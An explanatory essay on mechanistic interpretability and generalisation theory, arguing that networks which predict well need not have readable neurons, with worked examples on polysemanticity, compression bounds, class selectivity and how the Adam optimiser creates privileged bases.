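# Why neural networks that generalise well are not interpretable by default

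## What it means for a network to generalise and to be interpretable

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, not a person, sets these numbers. It starts from random values and changes them gradually until the function's outputs match a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text paired with the word that comes next. When training goes well, the network also gives good outputs on examples outside the collection, and researchers say that it generalises.

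The same network is usually very hard to read. Anyone with a copy can print out every number in it, but they would learn almost nothing from the numbers about how the network gets from a photograph to the word "cat". Models do a great deal, and people understand little of how they do it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this disparity the interpretability gap in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field. They point out that designers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. The gap is there by default in the sense that ordinary training has no objective for readability, so narrowing the gap takes extra work, either during training or afterwards.

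### A small network written out

A network with one hidden layer fits on one line:

y = W2 ReLU(W1 x + b1) + b2

Here x is the input and y the output, both lists of numbers. W1 and W2 are matrices, and b1 and b2 are lists of constants called biases. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without that step, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the network could compute only weighted sums of its inputs plus constants.

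The network computes the distance between two input numbers if the rows of W1 are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), W2 is (1, 1), and all the biases are zero. For the input (5, 2), W1 gives (3, −3), ReLU turns this into (3, 0), and W2 adds the two values to give 3. For the input (2, 6), the steps are (−4, 4), then (0, 4), then 4.

The weights are the entries of W1 and W2, together with the biases, and they stay the same for every input once training is over. The pairs (3, 0) and (0, 4) are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. Each coordinate of the layer after ReLU is a neuron. The first neuron is active when the first number is the larger one. Its value is the size of the difference, and its outgoing weight adds that value to the answer. This is a complete description of what the neuron does, and the neuron is this easy to interpret only because the weights in this example were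 chosen to make it so.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many copies of this design. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Every layer then adds two things to each token's vector. The first is the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text. The second is the output of a block of the form above, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the whole step as h(new) = h(old) + a + f, where a is the attention output and f the MLP output. The vector h, usually called the residual stream, is thus a running sum of everything the layers have produced so far. After the last layer, a normalising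 step and one more matrix convert the final token's vector into a probability for every token that might come next. Newer models vary the MLP formula (Llama 3, for instance, multiplies two projections of the input together), but the distinction between weights and activations still applies.

### Loss, test data and generalisation

The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and training lowers it. For a language model, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a probability near zero gives a very large loss. The training set is the set of examples used to compute this loss and adjust the weights. For each batch of examples, the training procedure calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all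 the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

A low loss on the training set could come from memorising it, so researchers hold back a test set of examples from the same source that they don't use to adjust the weights. Good performance on these new examples is called in-distribution generalisation. For example, a model trained on some Wikipedia articles generalises in this sense if it predicts other Wikipedia articles well, but this doesn't show how well it would predict hospital notes. Keeping the two sets separate is hard when the training set is a large part of the web. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that even one copy of a benchmark's data in the training text can inflate a model's score on that benchmark.

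The whole definition concerns inputs and outputs. A network satisfies it or fails it whatever its activations look like.

### Features, circuits and universality

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens between a network's input and its output. Rai and colleagues compare it to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program, or "binary". Compilation removes the names and comments that made the program legible, so a programmer can inspect every instruction but has to work out what each one is for. Interpreting a network may be harder, because a binary usually comes from source code that a person wrote. A trained network has no such source code, and there is no guarantee that a tidy original exists to recover.

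Rai and colleagues divide the field into the study of features, of circuits and of universality. They define a feature as a property of the input that a person can understand and that the model's activations encode. Given the token "dog", a language model may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

Features describe what information is present in a model, and circuits are meant to describe how the model extracts and uses it. If the model is treated as a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weighted connections between them, a circuit is a part of that graph that carries out a particular behaviour. In later work, nodes can also be whole components of the model. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has already occurred. For example, a text may contain "Mr Dursley", with the name split into the pieces "D", "urs" and "ley", and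 later reach "Mr D" again. By then, one attention head (a layer has several, working in parallel) has recorded in the residual stream that "urs" came after "D". A second head reads that record and raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

Universality is the extent to which similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. Many detailed studies use toy or small models, and their findings apply to large models only if the same structures form there. Otherwise, each new model has to be investigated separately. The evidence so far is discouraging for single neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that only about 1 to 5% of neurons recur across GPT-2 models that began training from different random weights, although those few are often interpretable. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up with five models trained from scratch,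 found that deleting the recurring neurons significantly raises the loss, so they do affect the predictions. The follow-up still lists universality as an open question.

The word "feature" has a second use. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applies it to directions in activation space, where a direction is a fixed combination of neurons. In a layer with two neurons, the direction (0.6, 0.8) means "0.6 of the first neuron together with 0.8 of the second", and a single neuron is the special case (1, 0) or (0, 1). It is clearer to call the property of the input a "feature" and the vector that encodes it a "feature direction". Definitions also differ over whether a feature must be understandable to humans. Rai and colleagues require this. Barez and colleagues begin from "concepts", reusable units of information that need not have any natural human description,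 though they concede that most research looks at the ones people can name. A network could therefore be full of well-organised information and still have few features in Rai and colleagues' sense.

### A neuron with four topics

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. They describe such a model as in some sense the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". One neuron in the model they studied responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

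Anyone can read this neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and compute its activation on any token of any text, but these numbers don't come labelled with what they mean. Someone who sees only that the activation is high cannot tell whether the text is a bibliography or a conversation. The outgoing weights don't distinguish them either, because they are the same in all four cases and so cannot simply mean "expect Korean next". Only the rest of the layer, taken together, can separate the cases, and many of its neurons also respond to a mix of inputs.

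Researchers call a neuron of this sort polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one feature monosemantic. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the usual definition. The neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must also alter the behaviour associated with each. This excludes a neuron that is active on Korean text but has no effect on the rest of the model. Image classifiers also have polysemantic neurons. One in Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One possible cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer stores features along overlapping directions.

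### What a reading has to achieve

A label such as "the Korean neuron" is easy to assign, so we need criteria for whether it is correct. Bricken and colleagues set out three requirements for a useful breakdown of a layer into parts. First, we must be able to describe when each part is active, in a way that makes sense on diverse data, including artificial examples designed to test the description. Second, we must be able to explain how each part affects later computation, and this explanation must fit the description of when the part is active. Third, the parts together must explain a significant portion of what the layer does, because a few clear examples are not enough to show that a network is understood.

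*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats an explanation as a stand-in for the function from input to activation, so it has to indicate both which inputs activate the neuron strongly and which do not. The paper's example is an imaginary neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" fits all three of those pictures, so a judge who saw only them would give it full marks, but it wrongly predicts activity on the other three. The label "dog" misses the cat. One way to score a label is to divide the number of pictures where the label applies and the neuron is active by the number where at least one of these is true. This gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33, which correctly ranks "pet" first.

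According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common way to check a neuron's label is to show raters the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the label fits. The label "animal" passes this test. Of the 18 scoring methods they examined, only five passed two basic checks, which test whether the score falls when the label is made much too narrow or much too broad. They also insist that a label be tested on different data from the data that suggested it, just as a network is tested on data it wasn't trained on.

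Their framework covers only the input side. Testing the output side requires an intervention, which means changing the activation, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for the colour blue, whose activation would be large on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Raising or lowering that activation would shift the model's output towards or away from things to do with blue. A part of a network is therefore interpretable if someone can describe when it is active and how it affects the output, accurately enough to predict cases that nobody used in writing the description.

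### Readable by degrees

Most neurons in the one-layer model do badly by that standard. In a blinded rating, the annotator could not form even a hypothesis about the median neuron. But readability comes in degrees, and some neurons are readable as they are. In the 2010s, researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

A single neuron can also be easy to interpret in one part of its activation range and hard to interpret in another. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how easily one can tell apart the examples that activate different units in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. On their strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as the units of a transcoder, a sparse substitute for the layer that is trained to be easier to interpret. When the examples came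 from the whole activation range, the neurons scored noticeably worse. Bricken and colleagues had already warned that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who checks only the top examples. The easily interpreted part of the range still matters to the model's predictions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest activations and added a trained linear correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than those of the transcoder version.

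Small groups of neurons can also have a clear function. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, chooses between "is" and "are" to match a subject. About 200 MLP neurons accounted for the choice almost perfectly. When they held the other MLP neurons at their average values, the model still gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Researchers would still have to work out what each of the 200 neurons does, but the short list is a far better starting point than the full set.

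*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched the same model for such groups without choosing the behaviours beforehand. One group has six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 sampled prompts ending in "an", deleting the six neurons changed the probability of the model's preferred next token by 0.42 on average. That probability averaged 0.57 before the deletion. Keeping the six, plus four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and deleting the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers changed the probability by only 0.08. Deleting any one of the six has almost no effect, so this interpretation applies to the group, and it doesn't establish what else each neuron does on other text.

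Shilov and colleagues found thousands of small groups of neurons, including groups for plurals, closing brackets and addition. But they could explain the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The remaining prompts may involve computations that no small group of neurons performs, or the search may have missed the groups that perform them.

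## Why good predictions do not require readable internals

Training lowers a loss that depends only on the network's outputs and the correct answers, so activations affect the loss only through those outputs. For example, we can add two neurons to the small network from the previous section, which computes the distance between two numbers. Both new neurons compute ReLU(x1 + x2), and their outgoing weights are 3 and −3. For the input (5, 2), each has an activation of 7, so they add 21 and −21 to the answer, which is still 3. They cancel for every other input too, so the loss is unchanged, but a person reading the network now has to explain two very active neurons that together have no effect on the output.

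Many training runs use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which can change how readable a network is as a side effect. It would gradually shrink the useless pair, making this network easier to read, but it can also make a network harder to read. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by weights w1 and w2, adds the results, and must give 2 for the input (1, 1). The weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both work. Most people would find (2, 0) easier to describe because it ignores one input, but weight decay favours (1, 1) because its squared weights add up to 2 rather than 4.

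The usual measure of generalisation also doesn't depend on the network's internals. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define a classifier's generalisation gap as the difference between the probability that it mislabels a new example from the source and the fraction of training examples it mislabels. The error rate on a test set estimates that probability. Good generalisation requires a low training error as well as a small gap. A network that guesses at random among ten classes has a gap of roughly zero, but it is wrong about 90% of the time on both the training and test sets.

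Networks that generalise well might still be readable if the generalisation gap is small only in networks whose internals are orderly, and if people can read that order. Whether this is so depends on why networks generalise, which theorists still dispute.

### Networks that fit random labels

Classical learning theory explains a small gap between training and test error by limits on the set of functions a learning procedure can produce. If the set is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be luck. Theorists call this flexibility the set's capacity, and for neural networks it is related to the number of weights.

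Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this explanation by training standard image classifiers on random labels. They randomised the training labels of CIFAR10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and left the network, the training method and its settings unchanged. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance. With the true labels and no regularisation (weight decay and similar measures against overfitting), the same network again reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test set.

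The result held across different networks and datasets. A plain network with a single hidden layer fitted 99.34% of the random CIFAR10 labels. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels, although the researchers had not retuned any settings for the task. Networks could even fit labels to images made of random noise.

The number of weights cannot explain these results, because it was the same whether the gap was 14 points or 90. The small Inception network also had ample capacity, with 1,649,402 weights, more than 27 for every image in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can assign any labels to n examples of d numbers each. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so 123,072 weights would be enough to memorise labels for all 60,000 images. Regularisation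 doesn't explain the results either, since adding weight decay and randomly cropping the training images raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to flexibility. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), a family with one adjustable number and infinite capacity. For any number of points, one can place them so that adjusting α alone produces any pattern of labels. In large networks, by contrast, more parameters can accompany better generalisation. Test error often rises as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then falls again as the network grows further, a pattern called double descent.

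A network can memorise its training data and also learn something general. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels can help a network when it is later trained on new images, though under some conditions it hurts. The network can learn useful information about images even when the labels are meaningless.

### Simplicity and flatness

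If many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, generalisation depends on which one training finds. The most popular explanation for why networks generalise is that training is biased towards simple functions, where "simple" can refer to any of several quantities.

One of these is the size of the weights. In the example with two weights, gradient descent starting from (0, 0) reaches (1, 1) even without weight decay, because every step changes both weights equally. Zhang and colleagues point out that in linear models, stochastic gradient descent always converges to a solution with small weights in this sense. Other theorists use smoothness, meaning how gradually the output changes with the input.

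Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a function, is a more general measure. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes the bias towards simple functions as a prior, which gives each function a probability before any data come in and gives simpler functions higher probabilities. If a function with high prior probability fits the training data, we should expect it to have a smaller error on new data.

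Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers need proxies. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates a trained model's description length without examining its activations, using the area between its loss curve and the level at which the loss settles. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per example to 2 bits over the first 1,000 examples and then stays there, the estimate is half of 8 times 1,000, or 4,000 bits.

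Several studies linked better generalisation to flat regions of the loss, where small changes to a network's weights barely raise the loss. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) note in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that other studies found networks can also generalise well in sharp regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot.

One problem is that the same function can look flat or sharp depending on how the network's weights are scaled. In the original distance network, multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged. But for the input (5, 2), adding 0.1 to that outgoing weight now changes the output by 3 instead of 0.3.

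*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) tested eight single measures of this kind. Each measure predicts that the network with the lower score in a pair has the smaller gap, and the paper counted how often that prediction was wrong. None of the eight had a low error rate in every setting. In one setting, a ResNet18 image classifier without batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations during training), the best measure was wrong on 16.2% of pairs.

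All these quantities describe weights, outputs or losses. A network can score well on any of them whether or not its neurons correspond to anything people have a word for.

### How short is a compressed network?

Compression bounds come closest to a guarantee. They rest on the fact that there are few short descriptions. At most 2^L models can have a code of exactly L bits, so if L is small, there are few chances for one of them to fit the training data by luck. In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

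gap ≤ Δ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent training examples and Δ is the range of the loss. Let the loss be the error rate, so that Δ is 1, and take 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01. A model with a 1,000-bit code then has a gap of at most about 6 percentage points. For a code of a million bits, the formula gives 186 points, which is no information at all, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

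Any code can be used, as long as it is fixed before anyone sees the data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a bound of this family depends on only two properties of the chosen model, its probability under the prior and its performance on the training data. The bound doesn't depend on how someone found the model or whether anyone can understand it.

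For years these bounds were vacuous for language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds, but only for versions of GPT-2 compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text, according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). The 2024 paper counted tokens rather than whole documents as data points and obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

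Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter, and a code of 3 bits per parameter. The model's loss on new tokens then exceeds its training loss by at most about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) per token. The training loss is around 2 nats (2.9 bits), so the bound guarantees a loss on new tokens of at most about 5.5 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among the 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 15.6 bits. The bound is informative but loose, since the gap people observe in practice is tiny.

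*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the shortest codes so far. At each step, a "student" model generates candidate batches of training text, and a "teacher" model, which trains on real data, picks one. The code records only the teacher's picks. Anyone with the code, the student's starting weights and the same random seed can regenerate the candidates and repeat the training. For language models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the code is roughly 1 bit per parameter. In Finzi and colleagues' example, going from 3 bits per parameter to 1 would cut the largest term in the bound from about 1.2 nats to 0.4.

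For a model with a billion parameters, 1 bit per parameter makes a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. That is small compared with the 20 billion tokens of training data, and the bound depends on this ratio. But 125 megabytes could hold about 20 million words of ordinary English at one byte per character, which would take nearly two months to read at 250 words a minute without a break. The code itself is a long list of numbers that identify batches of synthetic text. A person who read all of it would know how to rebuild the student but would learn nothing about how the student works.

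A much shorter code may exist, since Qiu and colleagues' figure is an upper limit. They also found that larger models need fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, so a large network is less complicated than its number of parameters suggests. Still, even a code a thousand times shorter would take a million bits, roughly the size of a 20,000-word text. Whether anyone could read it would depend on the language it was written in.

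### An unsettled theory

Theorists disagree about how much of this counts as an explanation. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that established tools, including compression bounds, already explain the puzzling results. In his view, a learner needs a flexible set of functions and a soft preference for the simpler ones that fit the data.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the classical theorems connect generalisation to the capacity of a whole set of functions, whereas the newer accounts explain it by the simplicity of the one function that training finds. They know of no theorem showing that an individual function generalises because it is simple. Compression bounds apply to individual models, but they are tight only if models with high prior probability fit the data. That is an assumption about the world, or at least about our datasets, and calling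 the preference for simple models "Occam's razor" does not justify the assumption.

This objection seems right to me about explanation, though a bound can still certify a particular model without explaining why training found it. Finzi and colleagues similarly concede that the shape of the training curve in their own work is evidence that a language model's complexity is low, but doesn't explain why it is low.

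Basic technical results are also recent. Researchers had long assumed that the area under the loss curve "contains" the description of the trained model, but nobody had shown in what sense this was rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the excess part of that area limits a form of parameter description length. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book-length survey of the theory, Zhao (2026) concludes that no single classical framework explains the success of deep learning.

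### Simple in which language?

The simplicity accounts suggest an argument for readable internals. A network that generalises computes a simple function, a simple function has a short description, and people can understand short descriptions. So with enough effort, we should be able to understand the network.

Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that description length depends on the encoding, so a hypothesis that is short in one encoding can be long in another. For example, to check whether a number is even, one only needs to look at the last digit in binary, but in base three one has to add up all the digits and check whether the sum is even. Similarly, a network's function may be short when described in terms of its architecture and training method, as in Qiu and colleagues' code, but very long when described in terms of words like "dog" and "plural".

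A short description can still be unclear. A zip file is shorter than the document it came from but much harder to read, because compression removes the redundancy that readers depend on.

A network that computes a simple function also need not be simple itself. The distance network with two cancelling neurons computes exactly the same function as the version without them, so we cannot infer anything about the extra pair from the function's simplicity. The function may also be only partly simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an analysis of linear models in which the learned function has a smooth component, which makes the useful predictions, and a spiky component, which fits noise in the training labels and does little harm elsewhere. There may be no better way to describe the spiky component than to list the labels it fits.

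Compressibility does remove one obstacle to understanding a network, because nobody could understand one that had no description shorter than its full list of weights. On a few mathematical tasks, small networks first memorise the examples and then learn an exact rule, which researchers have worked out. But those tasks had short solutions that could be written in familiar mathematics.

### Penalising and rewarding selective neurons

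One can also test directly whether easily labelled neurons help a network to predict. Morcos and colleagues measured class selectivity, which compares a neuron's average activation on its favourite class with its average on all the others:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A neuron whose activation averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. One that is active only on cats scores 1, and one that is equally active on all classes scores 0. In convolutional networks, the researchers treated each feature map, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image, as a single unit.

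They then deleted units one at a time by setting their activations to zero. If selective units contributed most to the network's accuracy, deleting them should have done the most damage. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In networks trained on CIFAR10 it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage. Batch normalisation, which usually improves training, also made units less selective.

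Morcos and colleagues found that networks which generalise well depend less on individual units. They trained 200 networks on CIFAR10 that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best lost less accuracy when units were deleted than the five that generalised worst. The researchers had expected this because a network that memorises has a longer minimum description and so needs more of its capacity, which makes a random deletion more likely to hit something it uses.

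Deletion is a flawed test, though. If several units carry the same information, deleting one of them does little damage even when the information is essential. Later deletion studies disagreed, and one that removed many units together suggested that selectivity is useful after all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss:

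loss = usual loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises class-selective units during training, and a positive α rewards them. The experiment used 20 networks for each setting, each trained from a different random starting point.

For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they obtained these results with the penalty:

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
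| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from ordinary training |

A smaller network, ResNet20, did not improve on CIFAR10, but its selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points.

The penalty applied only to single units, so training might have moved the selectivity into combinations of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had removed much of the selectivity.

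These results cover only image classifiers, and class selectivity is a narrow measure of readability. A unit that detects fur would get a low selectivity score because it would be active on cats, dogs and bears, yet its label would be easy to understand. Morcos and colleagues say they did not test selectivity for such features.

Rewarding class selectivity clearly reduced accuracy. In ResNet18, the drop was significant even at the smallest reward that Leavitt and Morcos tried, and accuracy was down to about 25% at a reward strength of α = 5. Units could easily have become more selective by staying silent on most images, but most were still active on at least 80% of inputs after accuracy had begun to fall. Ordinary training had already produced about as much class selectivity as these networks could have without losing accuracy.

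## Why neurons mix features even when there is room for all

A network can end up with polysemantic neurons, which mix several features, even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The usual explanation for these neurons is that the network has too few. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, write that a neuron encodes several features "to accommodate the model's limited number of neurons". A shortage can have this effect, and it is the usual reason given for superposition.

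### Reordering, scaling and rotating

A network's outputs don't determine which neuron does what. In the distance network from earlier, we can swap the two neurons if we move their incoming and outgoing weights with them. The activations for the input (5, 2) change from (3, 0) to (0, 3), and the answer is still 3. A layer of 512 neurons, like the one in Bricken and colleagues' model, has 512 × 511 × ... × 1 possible orderings, or about 10^1166, and they all give the same outputs.

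Rescaling a ReLU neuron by any positive factor c, as in the earlier example about flatness, doesn't change the outputs either, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). A neuron's position in the layer and the size of its activations therefore mean nothing by themselves. Moving or rescaling a neuron doesn't mix features, though, so a neuron that was active only on Korean text still is.

Rotation can mix features. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for "in French" (with value f) and one for "about sport" (with value s). A 45-degree rotation replaces the activations (f, s) with

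h1 = (f − s)/√2 and h2 = (f + s)/√2

| Text | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| French, not about sport | (3, 0) | (2.12, 2.12) |
| About sport, not French | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| French and about sport | (3, 2) | (0.71, 3.54) |

Both neurons respond to both features, so anyone inspecting them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But both features can be recovered exactly, f as (h1 + h2)/√2 and s as (h2 − h1)/√2. The two feature directions are still at right angles, so there is no interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same 45-degree rotation to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also lists rotated features as a separate cause of polysemanticity.

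If a layer's activations are rotated and the next step in the network is a matrix, that matrix can include the reverse rotation, so the outputs stay the same. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, illustrate this with a network that has no nonlinearity, y = W2 W1 x. For any rotation O, the network W2 O⁻¹ O W1 x computes the same function. A neuron in this network could therefore stand for any feature, or any mixture of features, without changing the predictions.

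*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemanticity in general to this freedom of rotation. It cites neurons near the end of ResNet50, an image classifier. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to hedge mazes and toy terriers. Rotation can't fully explain these neurons, because ResNet50 applies a ReLU before their activations, which limits which rotations are harmless.

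### Why nonlinearities favour the neuron axes

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on the axes. Suppose the two values before ReLU are f = 3 and s = −2. On the original axes, ReLU turns (3, −2) into (3, 0). On the rotated axes, the same values are (3.54, 0.71). Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (3, −2) again. If the task requires removing negative values of s, the unrotated network does it with one neuron, but the rotated network fails.

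*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the axes of such a layer a privileged basis, meaning that something about the network makes these directions different from all others. Training can then lower the loss by aligning features with neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) treats the activation function as the more basic cause of this alignment. On this account, neurons often match concepts because the function singles out the neuron axes, and a function that singled out other directions could align features with those instead.

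Brown and colleagues tested whether the axes matter in practice. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR10 and applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the nonlinearity. They then froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, and repeated this layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

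But training doesn't always arrive at the same axes. When Brown and colleagues paired up the neurons of two networks trained from different random weights, the match was imperfect, and it hardly improved when they made the networks 32 times wider. The match is still better than chance, as *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that separately trained image classifiers match more closely neuron by neuron than they do after a random rotation.

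A privileged basis also doesn't guarantee readable neurons. Sometimes the calculation itself needs mixtures. A network can multiply two numbers, for example, by using

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

and approximating each square with a few ReLU neurons. All of those neurons respond to both x and y, although there are only two inputs to represent and plenty of neurons. Someone who expected one neuron for x and one for y would call them polysemantic, but they are doing what the task requires.

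Researchers disagreed early on about whether individual neurons are easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activate a single neuron with those that most strongly activate a random combination. They found the two sets about equally coherent and concluded that individual neurons have no special status. Bau and colleagues disputed this in *Network Dissection* (2017). They scored each unit of an image classifier by how well its active regions matched objects, parts and textures labelled by people. After they rotated a layer, far fewer of its units matched a label, even though the layer still contained the same information.

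Bau and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they applied a fixed rule across a whole labelled dataset, whereas a few top images can make a mixed direction look coherent. Their result also fits the retraining experiment. But a neuron can be more readable than a random direction and still respond to both lipstick and wild boars.

### Outliers in the residual stream

Attention and MLP blocks read from and write to a transformer's residual stream through matrices, and no ReLU is applied to the stream's own coordinates. We could therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix to compensate. As Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, this means the individual coordinates should have no special significance. In a stream with d coordinates, a feature along a random direction contributes about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate,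 or just under 3% in the 1,280-coordinate model they studied.

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, some coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues saw similar outliers in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had between 20 and 60 of them.

The researchers tested whether the axes were special by measuring kurtosis, which is how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should roughly follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The actual kurtosis was far above 3, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations. The extreme values were therefore tied to the particular axes in which the model stores its weights.

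To find the cause of the outliers, they replaced the normalising step, which treats coordinates individually, with a version that gives the same result on any rotated axes. The outliers remained. They also considered rounding error, since computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers, but rotating all the matrices of a trained model barely changed its loss. Finally, they trained a model with a different fixed rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. Its stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 and its loss matched that of the ordinary model, so transformers evidently don't need special coordinates to predict well.

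That left the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Most language models are trained with Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights in the ratio 3 to 4, but Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's first step is exactly along the gradient. So Adam's path, unlike that of gradient descent, depends on the choice of axes.

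Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, because they had reached that conclusion by ruling out other causes. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested it directly on a 12-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell curve's value with Adam, but stayed at about the bell curve's value throughout training with stochastic gradient descent, even though that took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) used a version of Adam that rescales on rotated axes, which effectively eliminated the outliers.

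The effect occurs in attention heads as well as in the residual stream. Two weight matrices determine which positions a head attends to, and only their product matters, so rotating both together doesn't change the head's attention. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that differed at the start only by such rotations. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56%.

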